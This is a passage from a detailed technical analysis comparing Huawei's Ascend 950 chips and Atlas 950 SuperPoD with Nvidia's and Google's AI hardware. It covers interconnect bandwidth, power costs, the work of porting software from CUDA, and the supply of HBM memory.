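| Power per chip | 1.6 kilowatts | 1.6 kilowatts | 2.5 kilowatts | 1.1 kilowatts |
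| Power per group | 1.6 megawatts | 12.8 megawatts | 0.18 megawatts | 10 megawatts |

All the speeds are manufacturers' peak figures. The power figures don't cover the same equipment, which makes Huawei look better in the table than it should. Huawei's figures are for compute cabinets at about 100 kilowatts each, without the communications cabinets or the cooling plant. Nvidia's come from dividing 100 megawatts by 40,000, the number of GPUs Nvidia says a site of that size can run, so they should include everything else on the site. Google gave nearly 10 megawatts for a full Ironwood group when it introduced the chip in 2025.

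In 8-bit arithmetic, the Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July has three-quarters of the peak speed of one Nvidia rack, and the full design would match six racks. But Nvidia's lead depends on the precision. Its Rubin GPU is 3.8 times as fast as Google's Ironwood chip in 8-bit arithmetic but 1.7 times as fast in 16-bit. Huawei has not given a 16-bit speed for its 950DT chip, but if it is half the 8-bit speed, as is usual, the exhibited machine would be about 1.6 times as fast as the Nvidia rack in 16-bit.

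Huawei does better on memory. Training a model with 10 trillion parameters needs at least 160 terabytes. If 80 per cent of each chip's memory is usable, that takes about 690 Rubin GPUs in ten racks, which have to communicate over the slower scale-out network. The same model takes about 2,080 Ascend 950DTs, which would fit in a full-size Atlas 950 but not quite in two of the 1,024-chip machines. It takes about 970 of Google's Ironwood chips, roughly a tenth of the largest Ironwood group.

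Ironwood's group is the largest, but some of its chips are many links apart. They form a three-dimensional torus, a block in which each chip links to six neighbours and every row closes into a loop. In one possible block of 9,216 chips, measuring 16 by 16 by 36, the chips farthest apart are 34 links from each other by the shortest route. Bandwidth between distant parts is also low. Cutting this block in half, halfway along its long side, would cut 256 loops twice each, or 512 links. At 100 gigabytes per second each way, those links give each of the 4,608 chips in one half about 11 gigabytes per second to the other half.

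Google can accept this because the traffic on its systems is known in advance. According to Xu and colleagues, the TPU compiler generates the communication, and routing software fixes one path for each pair of chips when a job starts. A torus works well for summing gradients around a ring, since each chip exchanges data only with its neighbours, but poorly for an all-to-all exchange among thousands of experts. Huawei's design should handle all-to-all exchanges better, though the company hasn't shown that all the chips in a full Atlas 950 can use their bandwidth between cabinets at the same time.

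### Does Nvidia's bandwidth collapse outside the rack?

Eric Xu told journalists in September that Nvidia's latest NVL72 offers 1.8 terabytes per second inside the rack but only 0.2 outside it, according to 中国经济网. He contrasted this with UnifiedBus, which he said offers up to 800 gigabytes per second between cabinets. He didn't say whether the figures were per chip or whether they counted one direction or both.

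Xu's Nvidia figures fit the previous rack, the GB300 NVL72, if they are per GPU and count both directions. Each GPU in that rack can send 0.9 terabytes per second over NVLink and receive as much, and its network adapter carries 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second each way. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) says the new rack doubles both. The new racks were only starting to ship when Xu spoke. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* put them at about 20 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for that quarter. So Xu described the rack most customers were then receiving, not Nvidia's latest.

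| Bandwidth per chip, terabytes per second | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Atlas 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the rack | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Between racks | 0.2 | 0.45 | Up to 0.8 |
| Size of the drop | 9 times | 6.7 times | 2.5 times |

Nvidia has lowered its figure for Rubin's NVLink bandwidth since launch. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives 14.4 terabytes per second for a tray of four GPUs, or 3.6 per GPU, but Nvidia's page now lists 3.0 per GPU. The 0.45 terabytes per second between racks seems to include more than the traffic between GPUs. The network adapters account for 0.4, and the remaining 0.05 matches each GPU's share of the bandwidth of the tray's BlueField processor, which mainly handles storage and security.

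Huawei's figures are harder to interpret. If the 950DT has the 72 lanes per chip described in the UB-Mesh paper, its bandwidth would be 2 terabytes per second in both directions combined with lanes of 112 gigabits per second, or 2 terabytes per second each way with lanes of 224 gigabits. If Xu's 800 gigabytes follows the same convention, Huawei's advantage between racks is 1.8 times in the first case and 3.6 times in the second, whereas Xu's own comparison implied four times.

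The 0.8 terabytes per second is probably part of the Huawei 950DT's total of 2.0, so a chip using all 0.8 would have 1.2 left for traffic within its own cabinet. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has separate hardware for each network and can use both at full speed.

Comparing bandwidth with computing speed strengthens Xu's argument, because a faster chip needs data sooner. By DeepSeek's ratio for its larger V4 model, a Rubin GPU at peak 8-bit speed needs about 2.9 terabytes per second. NVLink can just about supply that, but the connection between racks supplies only a sixth of it. A 950DT needs only about 0.15 terabytes per second, and Huawei offers several times that.

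An operator can often avoid the problem by keeping a model's experts in one rack. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, about a third of the usable memory of a Vera Rubin NVL72. The drop matters most in training, and for models much larger than today's open ones.

Xu also said that Nvidia had first aimed for a group of 256 GPUs and ended up with 72 because NVLink was largely confined to the rack. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Nvidia did announce a 256-GPU system in 2022, for its older H100 chip, but never put it into production because the optical modules and second layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. So Nvidia could extend NVLink beyond the rack but judged that the drawbacks were too great. Huawei accepted much the same drawbacks with CloudMatrix384.

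Nvidia is trying again with its announced NVL576, which would join eight racks using copper inside each rack, co-packaged optics between them and two layers of switches. Bandwidth would then drop only beyond the eight racks, instead of beyond each one. But SemiAnalysis expects the NVL576 to arrive late or in small numbers because of problems with the optics, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*.

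Kyber, Nvidia's denser rack for 144 GPUs, also has reported problems. SemiAnalysis said in July that it had slipped to 2028, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). The difficulty is the midplane, a 78-layer circuit board that replaces more than 20,000 cables. Nvidia denied the delay and said its plans were unchanged, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap that placed two racks back to back, after cloud companies objected to the odd design and the maintenance it would need. For now, 72 GPUs is the largest NVLink group that Nvidia ships in quantity.

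### More chips, more power

Huawei's basic approach is to make up for slower chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis described this trade-off in April 2025, when it compared CloudMatrix384 with the GB200 NVL72, then Nvidia's leading rack. An Ascend 910C was about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, but Huawei connected more than five times as many chips. CloudMatrix384 reached 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, almost twice as much as the Nvidia rack, with 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

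Huawei needed a lot of equipment and electricity to achieve this. CloudMatrix384 filled 16 racks, four of which held only switches, and needed 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip. It used 4.1 times as much power as the Nvidia rack. Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei's chips were a generation behind, but that its method of connecting them was arguably a generation ahead.

That comparison is out of date because both companies have replaced the chips. The table below updates its efficiency figures using the power figures above, assuming that a 950DT runs 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit speed.

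| Power Huawei needs, compared with Nvidia, for the same | CloudMatrix384 and GB200 NVL72 | Atlas 950 and Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing | 2.5 times | 5.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.9 times | 3.0 times |
| Memory capacity | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |

Huawei has fallen further behind on all three. The exhibited Atlas 950 would still beat one Nvidia rack in 16-bit computing by about as much as CloudMatrix384 did, but it needs 14 times as many chips and nearly nine times the power. The ratio in the last row would have stayed at about 1.2 if the 950DT's memory had not been cut from 144 to 96 gigabytes.

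Part of the change could come from Nvidia's way of counting. Its figure of 40,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts depends on MaxLPS, software that keeps racks below a power limit so that operators don't have to reserve electricity for the worst case. According to Andy730's *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, Nvidia's Ian Buck said this allows up to 40 per cent more racks on the same supply. Without that gain, the ratios in the last column would be about 3.9, 2.1 and 1.3, still higher than in 2025, even though Huawei's figures leave out cooling and some of the switches.

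This trade-off may make sense in China. Patel and colleagues argued that China is short of advanced chips but not of electricity, having added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the US grid has in total. A company there loses little by spreading its chips out and connecting them with optics that use a lot of power. The design is less attractive where electricity is expensive or the grid connection is small. A site with 10 megawatts for computing could run about 6,400 Ascend 950DTs, with a peak of 5.9 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, or 4,000 Rubin GPUs, with a peak of 70 EFLOPS.

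### What the electricity costs

If electricity costs 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour and the machines run all year at the powers in the first table, one Vera Rubin NVL72 draws 180 kilowatts and uses about 1.58 million kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $158,000. Matching its peak 8-bit speed would take about 1,370 Ascend 950DTs. These would draw 2.14 megawatts, and their electricity would cost $1.87 million a year, nearly 12 times as much. The ratio is the same at any electricity price, if both pay the same price.

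The gap is smaller when a model generates answers, because memory bandwidth then usually limits the speed. About 346 Ascend 950DTs can read memory as fast as the 72 Rubin GPUs. Their electricity would cost $473,000 a year, three times as much as the Rubin GPUs' electricity. Real costs would also depend on how much of each machine's peak performance the software can use. Huawei's more generous links may help with that, but they would have to help a great deal to close the larger, twelvefold gap.

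At the same electricity price, Huawei's 256,000-card cluster would cost about $350 million a year to power. About 13,400 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs would match its peak 8-bit speed and cost about $29 million a year to power. They would fill 187 racks, fewer than Nvidia currently ships in a week.

### UnifiedBus and its open rivals

Nvidia's NVLink and Google's interconnect are proprietary. Several groups are writing open standards that chip companies could use instead, and UnifiedBus competes with those standards for adopters.

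| Standard | Led by | Group size | Topology | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedBus | A community that Huawei initially leads | Depends on the machine, 8,192 in the full Atlas 950 design | Direct links, meshes, one or two layers of switches | Public specification, production use reported by Huawei |
| UALink | A consortium whose backers include AMD and Intel | Up to 1,024 | Direct links or one layer of switches | First specification April 2025, products emerging |
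| ESUN | Open Compute Project | Not fixed | One or more layers of Ethernet switches | Specification March 2026, products emerging |
| SUE-T | Open Compute Project, from a Broadcom design | Addresses for about 16,000, not a tested size | Mainly one layer of switches | Specification October 2026 |
| ETH+ | Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 512 in its published design | Two layers of switches | Specification September 2024, prototypes and some deployments reported |

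ESUN and SUE-T complement each other more than they compete. ESUN covers the links and switches, while SUE-T covers the chip's requests and their delivery and can run on top of ESUN. A company would need both to cover roughly what UnifiedBus covers.

UALink's limit is 1,024 because its addresses have 10 bits. The standard also forbids links between switches, so a larger group would need a different design. This restriction means that every switched route passes through a single switch, and the protocol needs fewer mechanisms to handle congestion and rerouting.

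Some rivals have features that public accounts of UnifiedBus don't describe. Since April 2026, UALink has had an option for switches to add up the chips' results. In the Llama example with eight chips, each chip sent 470 megabytes around a ring. If the switch did the adding, each chip would send its 268-megabyte block only once, which is 43 per cent less data.

The standards also differ in how much overhead they add to small messages. Xu and colleagues calculate that a 256-byte write takes 334 bytes with RDMA over Ethernet, so 77 per cent of the traffic is useful data. SUE-T over ESUN could reach at most 85 per cent. UALink puts data into units of 640 bytes, so a single 256-byte write uses only 40 per cent of one, though several messages can share a unit. The survey gives no figure for UnifiedBus.

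Huawei says it has delivered more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with the first version of UnifiedBus. If so, UnifiedBus is ahead of UALink, ESUN and SUE-T in practical use. However, more companies could supply parts compatible with its rivals. Neither side has yet shown large groups that mix chips from different makers.

### One protocol or several?

Huawei favours a single protocol partly because converting between protocols is wasteful. Besides causing delay, each conversion uses power, costs money and adds something that can fail, according to Tom's Hardware's report on Liao's 2025 talk, *Huawei to open-source its UB-Mesh data center-scale interconnect soon*. Liao later compared using several protocols to a journey by plane, train and car, where the changes take up much of the time. A single protocol also makes a chip's ports interchangeable, so a designer can use the same port for memory, a neighbouring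 chip or a distant rack.

Tests at another company provide some evidence that bus-like designs work better than ordinary networks. *Co-Fabric* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interconnect from the Chinese server maker IEIT Systems that, like UnifiedBus, treats all devices as peers and gives them one set of addresses. On a system of 64 AI chips, it cut the delay between servers by more than half compared with RDMA over Ethernet, and DeepSeek's R1 model ran 30 to 80 per cent faster. Peng and colleagues were testing their own product, but gains of this size are plausible. The results support using a bus inside a tightly connected group, as NVLink and UALink do, but they don't show that the same protocol should extend across the whole data centre.

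Specialised protocols can be simpler because each has less to do. SUE-T's specification treats congestion control as unnecessary in a network with one layer of switches, and designers can turn off one form of retransmission there. A single protocol for every distance has to include the functions that the most demanding network needs. UnifiedBus limits the added complexity by making many of these functions optional, but designers still have to choose among the options and test the combinations.

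There is also a commercial argument for separate protocols. Ethernet has many suppliers and improves quickly, so a customer can replace the switches between racks without changing the AI chips. Tom's Hardware made a similar point about UALink combined with Ultra Ethernet, a standard for the wider data centre, and doubted that customers would want to buy their whole infrastructure from one supplier.

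Programmers could have much of the convenience of a single protocol even if the two networks used different ones. Xu and colleagues propose giving chips the same commands for near and distant transfers and letting the hardware choose the network. Changing protocols would still take the microsecond or more that Liao says it does, but this wouldn't matter for many jobs. In the Llama training example, the exchange between copies of the model takes 0.13 seconds, so a few extra microseconds make no difference. When a model writes an answer, each collective may have only 4 to 10 microseconds, so one more is a significant delay. A single protocol therefore helps most with jobs that are sensitive to delay and too large for a rack. Huawei has published the fewest measurements for those jobs.

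## What software does it need?

Programs for Nvidia GPUs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which doesn't run on Ascend chips. Huawei's counterpart is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) describes as a bridge between AI frameworks and the chips. Many organisations have never written CUDA code but often use programs that contain it. How hard it would be for an organisation to move to Huawei depends largely on how much CUDA code its programs contain.

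### From PyTorch to the chip

Most developers write models in PyTorch, an open-source framework for the Python language. Suppose a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices on each of several Ascend chips and then adds up the results:

1. PyTorch passes the multiplication to TorchNPU, an adapter that Ascend for PyTorch's *torch-npu 2.14.0* describes as letting PyTorch call Ascend chips directly. In a simple program, the developer may only have to change the device name from "cuda" to "npu".
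2. CANN looks in its operator libraries for a kernel, a small program that performs this calculation on the chip.
3. CANN's runtime reserves memory, queues the kernel and starts it on the chip's cores.
4. For the addition, PyTorch calls HCCL, Huawei's library for collectives, which moves the data between chips.

| Layer | On Nvidia | On Ascend | What happens to existing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch with TorchNPU | Mostly carries over |
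| Operator libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's libraries | Carries over if CANN has the operator |
| Collectives | NCCL | HCCL | Carries over if the program calls them through PyTorch |
| Runtime | CUDA runtime | CANN runtime | Direct calls need rewriting |
| Kernels in Triton, a Python-like language | Triton | Triton Ascend | Can run, but may need rewriting for speed |
| Kernels in CUDA | CUDA C++ | Ascend C | Need rewriting |

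Software can depend on CUDA in unexpected places. In reinforcement learning, for example, the chips that train a model regularly send new parameters to the chips that run it. vLLM Ascend, the Ascend version of a popular program for running models, did not add a way to do this through HCCL, without CUDA or NCCL, until the end of June 2026, according to its *Release Notes* (2026).

The versions of all these layers also have to be compatible. The July release of vLLM Ascend needed CANN 9.0.1, TorchNPU 2.10.0 and Triton Ascend 3.2.1. TorchNPU has reached 2.14.0, so a company can't just install the newest version of everything.

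### Why CUDA kernels need rewriting

A GPU runs thousands of threads, and when some are waiting for data, the hardware switches to others. An Ascend chip has separate units for copying data, multiplying matrices and doing other arithmetic. According to *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026), the hardware doesn't coordinate these units automatically, so the kernel has to.

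*AscendCraft* (2026) describes the usual pattern in Ascend C, in which a kernel copies a block of data into the chip's internal memory, calculates with it and copies the result out. Suppose these three stages take 2, 3 and 2 microseconds per block. If the kernel finishes each block before starting the next, 100 blocks take 700 microseconds. If it copies some blocks while it calculates with others, each block after the first adds only 3 microseconds, the length of the slowest stage, and the total falls to 7 + 99 × 3 = 304 microseconds.

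To get this overlap, programmers have to choose block sizes that fit the memory, set up queues between the stages and insert barriers where one stage must wait for another. *AgenticCANN* (2026) warns that small mistakes in these settings can stop the program from compiling or make it access memory illegally. A CUDA programmer therefore has to reorganize the calculation as well as translate the commands. Xu announced in 2025 that the Ascend 950 would also support thread-based programming, which may make some kernels easier to translate.

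Getting a model to run is often easier than getting it to run fast. Suppose a program performs two simple operations on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of two-byte numbers. Each operation reads 33.6 megabytes and writes the same amount, so at the 950DT's memory speed the two take about 34 microseconds in total. A fused kernel combines the operations so that the matrix is read and written only once, which halves the time.

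*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on post-training DeepSeek-V4 models on an Ascend SuperPoD, describes much of this work. The developers fused chains of PyTorch operations and rewrote four Triton kernels in Ascend C. An organisation that only wants to try a model could skip this work, but one that pays for thousands of chips probably couldn't.

DeepSeek has since spared others some of the work. Reuters' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 it released programming tools for Ascend, developed with Huawei. They include an Ascend version of TileLang, a language for writing kernels that is simpler than CUDA. DeepSeek said in its announcement that every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version, and that its Ascend libraries for matrix multiplication, communication and attention match the ones it had released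 for Nvidia.

This helps companies whose software already uses DeepSeek's libraries, and it gives others tested code to copy. DeepSeek said that some of these components come close to the hardware's limits in important tests. That is believable for operators that its engineers had tuned with Huawei's help. Companies would still need to write new versions of their own CUDA kernels.

### PyPTO: one program for many chips?

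PyPTO is Huawei's own framework for writing kernels and larger parts of models in Python. It handles data in tiles, which are blocks sized to suit the hardware. For instance, the 33.6-megabyte matrix could be split into 1,024 tiles of 32 kilobytes, each holding 128 by 128 numbers. The chip's instructions then work on whole tiles. uv-xiao's *A First Look at PyPTO* lists instructions that load a tile, add two tiles or sum each row of a tile. Developers can set a tile shape and let PyPTO divide the data, or control the division themselves.

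According to its documentation, PyPTO (2026) compiles a program by breaking a graph of operations on whole matrices into operations on tiles, grouping those into blocks of work and scheduling the blocks on the chip's cores. Most developers can work with whole matrices, while specialists can adjust the tiles or blocks if the program runs too slowly.

Liao wants to extend the same approach to a whole SuperPoD. In Liao's account, a program also has scopes. The paper doesn't formally define a scope, but it is roughly a piece of work and the group of processors that share it and synchronize when they finish. The runtime has a description of the machine's levels, including the speed and delay at each. If a developer wants to spread tensor parallelism from one board to a whole SuperPoD, the runtime should only need to assign its scope to a different level. This would put Nested BSP into practice.

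PyPTO already works on single chips. The project's examples include important operators from DeepSeek, Qwen3, GLM and Gemma models, and scripts that run whole models.

There is much less evidence for programming many chips. A design proposal, posted for comment on GitHub by May 2026, stated that PyPTO "currently supports single-device programming" and described an interface for several devices. The interface had three levels (the host computer, the chip and groups of cores), compared with ten in Liao's hardware design. In April, PKUZHOU (2026) submitted code, *Port distributed comm abilities to PR444*, for communication between devices through HCCL in a runtime that executes PyPTO's tasks.

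The documentation lists support for "cluster training scenarios" from version 0.1.2, released in March. This probably means PyPTO kernels can run inside a training job on many chips while other software handles the communication. In September, Liao still wrote that PyPTO was "also meant for" programming SuperPoDs and clusters, and that it remained to be seen in practice whether this was the right approach. Nobody seems to have published a test of one PyPTO program controlling a full SuperPoD, so it's too early for buyers to count on this.

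The licence for the GitHub version of PyPTO allows people to use and change it only to develop software for systems with Huawei AI processors. A company that wants to keep its choice of hardware open would do better to write new kernels in Triton or TileLang, both of which have versions for Nvidia and Ascend.

### Which open models run?

Most companies that run open models don't write kernels. They use a serving program such as vLLM, which loads a model, groups users' requests and manages the key-value cache. vLLM supports Ascend chips through a plug-in that the community maintains separately from the main program, according to vLLM Ascend. Applications send requests to vLLM over a network, so a company can often switch chips without changing its applications.

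| Date in 2026 | vLLM Ascend version | Models added |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 0.18.0 | Kimi-K2, MiniMax-M2, GLM5 and Qwen3 families, all experimental |
| 3 June | 0.20.2, release candidate | DeepSeek V4 |
| 16 June | 0.21.0, release candidate | DeepSeek V4 on the Ascend 950 |
| 20 July | 0.23.0, release candidate | GLM-5.2 on older Ascend chips, Gemma 4 as experimental |

According to vLLM Ascend, the April release ran GLM5 and Qwen3 models "without any code modification", presumably because these models mostly use operations that the plug-in already supported. DeepSeek V4, however, needed new operators, a new attention method and changes to the cache.

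Support on the day of release can also mean different things. The Chinese business site 每经网 reported in a headline on 24 April that Ascend had been adapted for DeepSeek V4, but full support first appeared in a numbered vLLM Ascend version 40 days later. Engineers at DeepSeek and Huawei could run the model before then, and early test versions may have been available to others. A company that wants a stable release may well wait longer, since all the June and July versions were release candidates.

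Companies can also use DeepInfer, DeepSeek's code for serving V4.1 Flash. It has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A company with both kinds of hardware could therefore serve this model with the same program and compare the results directly.

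DeepSeek and Huawei also worked together on a SuperPoD of 128 Ascend 950 cards. That is an eighth the size of the machine exhibited in Shanghai, which suggests that even a major AI company doesn't need a very large SuperPoD for much of its serving.

### What goes wrong in porting

The vLLM Ascend release notes are the most detailed public record of the problems. Some operators were missing or didn't fit the hardware. Developers had to split one of DeepSeek V4's matrix multiplications because the chip couldn't handle a dimension above 65,536. An operator for Qwen3.5 was unavailable on the Ascend 950 until developers fixed it in June.

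Numerical errors are harder to notice. Small rounding differences between chips are usually harmless, but in July, a compressed version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters could alternate between correct and incorrect outputs on the Ascend 950. A software release that month fixed a fault that had silently corrupted the output of several models when they reused cached text. A company would need to compare answer quality on its own tasks, because a model that loads and responds quickly may still give wrong answers.

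Other faults appear only after a while. MiniMax 2.7 could hang or crash after 10 to 20 minutes under load on 16 cards. DeepSeek V4 Pro could use more and more memory until the service became unstable or failed. One component could respond to an error by returning an empty response marked as successful, so ordinary monitoring might miss it. In April, a user on vLLM's forum reported that a Qwen3.5 test on eight Ascend 910B cards had frozen at 8 per cent.

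These lists show that porting continues after the first successful run, since each new model or version can bring new faults. They don't show that Ascend is less reliable than Nvidia. Any large serving program has bugs, and developers help users by publishing them. Many of these faults also involved unusual settings, and newer versions may have fixed them.

There is little good public evidence on how long it takes a company to port its software to Ascend. Chu (2026) wrote in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend chips* that serving software had been tuned for CUDA for years, so adapting it to Ascend took a lot of time and brought slow returns. Chu's employer, Global Times, is a Chinese state newspaper with little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. None of these sources gives the number of engineers or weeks a typical company needs.

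AI agents that can test their own kernels will probably make rewriting CUDA code for Ascend chips faster and much cheaper than it was a few years ago. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) describes agents that write an Ascend kernel, measure its performance, work out what is slowing it down and try again. In one case, the agents started with only a mathematical definition and a way to check the answers, without an optimized kernel from Huawei. The paper states that one of its measures isn't a true speedup, because it compares the original program's total running time with only the new kernel's time on the chip.

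### What Huawei has opened

Huawei has acknowledged the complaints. According to its text of the 2025 keynote, Xu said customers raised many problems with Ascend after DeepSeek released its models openly. Huawei decided to make its money from hardware and open up CANN. It promised to open the interfaces to the compiler and the virtual instruction set, and to release the rest of CANN as open source.

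Huawei reported in February 2026 that it had finished making CANN open source, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). "Fully open source" is a slight exaggeration if the compiler remains closed, because outsiders can connect their tools to the compiler but can't repair it. They can now inspect and change most other parts of CANN, which should make it easier to find out why an operator fails.

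CANN also has a technical steering committee, project committees and special interest groups that include companies and universities. 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026) describes CANNLab, a free online environment where developers can write operators and test models without buying a chip.

The size of the developer community is less clear. Huawei counted 4 million Ascend developers in February, but Zhu Zhaosheng, who heads strategy for its computing business, said in September that the CANN open-source community had just over 5,200 monthly active users. The larger figure probably includes everyone who has ever registered. Zhu also said that Ascend had passed its turning point, and the progress with DeepSeek supports his claim for large Chinese AI companies. The smaller figure may be more relevant to a South African company looking for an experienced CANN engineer.

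### Does "no forced migration" hold?

The October promise that Gibson reported holds for the hardware, because an organisation can keep its Nvidia machines. Whether it holds for the software depends on what the organisation wants to move.

An organisation that runs a well-supported open model in vLLM has the easiest task. It can load the same model on Ascend, possibly in a different compressed version, and send some of its requests there. Most of the work is testing. An organisation that trains its own models in ordinary PyTorch can keep most of its code, but it has to check every operator and compare the trained models. If it relies on its own CUDA kernels, or on commercial software that supports only Nvidia, it has to rewrite the kernels, wait for the supplier to support Ascend, or keep that work on Nvidia hardware.

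A company that keeps both systems doesn't have to switch, but its engineers have to keep testing updates on two platforms. The extra work may be worth it to have a second supplier, especially if Nvidia chips are hard to get. It makes less sense for a small company with a few GPUs and no specialist staff.

Before buying, an organisation could rent Ascend chips and run its own model on them for several days at full load. A short demonstration would miss gradual growth in memory use and crashes that happen only under load. The trial should also include at least one software update, since the July version of vLLM Ascend ran one DeepSeek model about 15 per cent slower than the April version in some set-ups.

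## Can Huawei make enough, and who can buy?

Even a company that can move its software to Ascend has to find chips to buy. Eric Xu told journalists in September 2026 that Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet demand in China, let alone abroad. The main cause is a shortage of HBM. US export rules contribute to that shortage and also create a legal risk for anyone who buys the finished chips.

### Making an Ascend chip

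Production has four main steps:

1. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints the dies that do the calculating.
2. A memory company makes dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and stacks them to form HBM.
3. A packaging company mounts the calculating dies and the memory side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very dense wiring.
4. Huawei builds the finished chips into servers and cabinets.

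Export controls keep the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China, so SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines. This takes longer and leaves more room for error. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's view that this probably lowers the yield, the share of dies that work. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's latest process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin fits about twice as many.

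A poor process reduces yields most for large dies, because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The same formula gives 18 per cent for dies of 665 square millimetres, roughly the size of those in the Ascend 910C, and 35 per cent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. This probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller. Huawei's actual yields may be quite different, and manufacturers can often use a defective die by switching off its faulty cores.

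Even at a 35 per cent yield, SMIC should have enough capacity. A standard 300-millimetre wafer would give about 50 good dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s with two dies each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. To supply that many if a fifth of chips fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier chips, SMIC would have to process about 4,500 wafers a month. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer processes at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

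Huawei can't have all of that capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that SMIC also has to supply phone chip makers and Cambricon, a rival Chinese AI chip company. But Huawei is building its own factories, and SemiAnalysis expects that these could match SMIC's capacity by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

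Packaging may become harder with later chips. Huawei wants the Ascend 960 to be twice as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both with the same process. Most of the gain therefore has to come from putting more silicon into each package. A packaging failure would then waste more good dies and memory. But China has large, experienced packaging companies, so packaging is less of a weakness than printing the dies.

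### Why memory sets the limit

A 950DT with 96 gigabytes of HBM needs four stacks of 24 gigabytes each. The leading HBM suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The US restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the controls took effect. Epoch AI thinks about 80 per cent went to Huawei, and expects Huawei to use the last of them in 2026. Most are 16-gigabyte stacks of an older type, which suit the 910C but not the 950DT.

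New supply has to come mainly from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, and a smaller company, XMC. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) reported that high memory prices have given CXMT more money to expand into HBM. But money won't fix low yields quickly, because memory dies are hard to stack and one bad layer can ruin a stack.

Huawei has partly avoided the problem with the 950PR. According to Epoch AI, this chip has 128 gigabytes of memory that is probably close to LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Using this memory saves scarce HBM for the 950DT. But the Atlas 950 needs the 950DT, so making more 950PRs doesn't help Huawei build more Atlas 950s.

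Buyers are already paying more because of the shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in September that Huawei had raised the 950DT's indicated price to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), up 20 to 50 per cent in two months. At that price, the cards for a 1,024-chip SuperPoD cost at least $38 million, and the 950DT offers only about half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. The two would be equal at the price of about $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed for the 950DT.

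### How many chips in 2026 and 2027?

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. It gets this number by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Estimate for 2026 | Source of memory | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Memory other than HBM, possibly from CXMT | The number is a reported Huawei plan |
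| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM | How much Huawei had left, and how much smuggled HBM it used in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | Yields, and Huawei's share of CXMT's output, which Epoch AI puts at 75 per cent |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Epoch AI infers the amount from unusual revenue at two distributors and calls it highly speculative |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. This gives the estimate some support, though Huawei's expectations could be wrong. The split between chips matters more for the SuperPoD than the total. On Epoch AI's numbers, Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough to fill about 310 machines of 1,024 chips, or 39 of the full design.

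Other evidence suggests that even 320,000 could be too high. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its source. If CXMT and XMC supply very little, the HBM for three-quarters of Epoch AI's 950DT estimate has to come from somewhere else. One way to reconcile the estimate with the report is that Huawei gets HBM from a Chinese supplier and neither company wants to publicise it.

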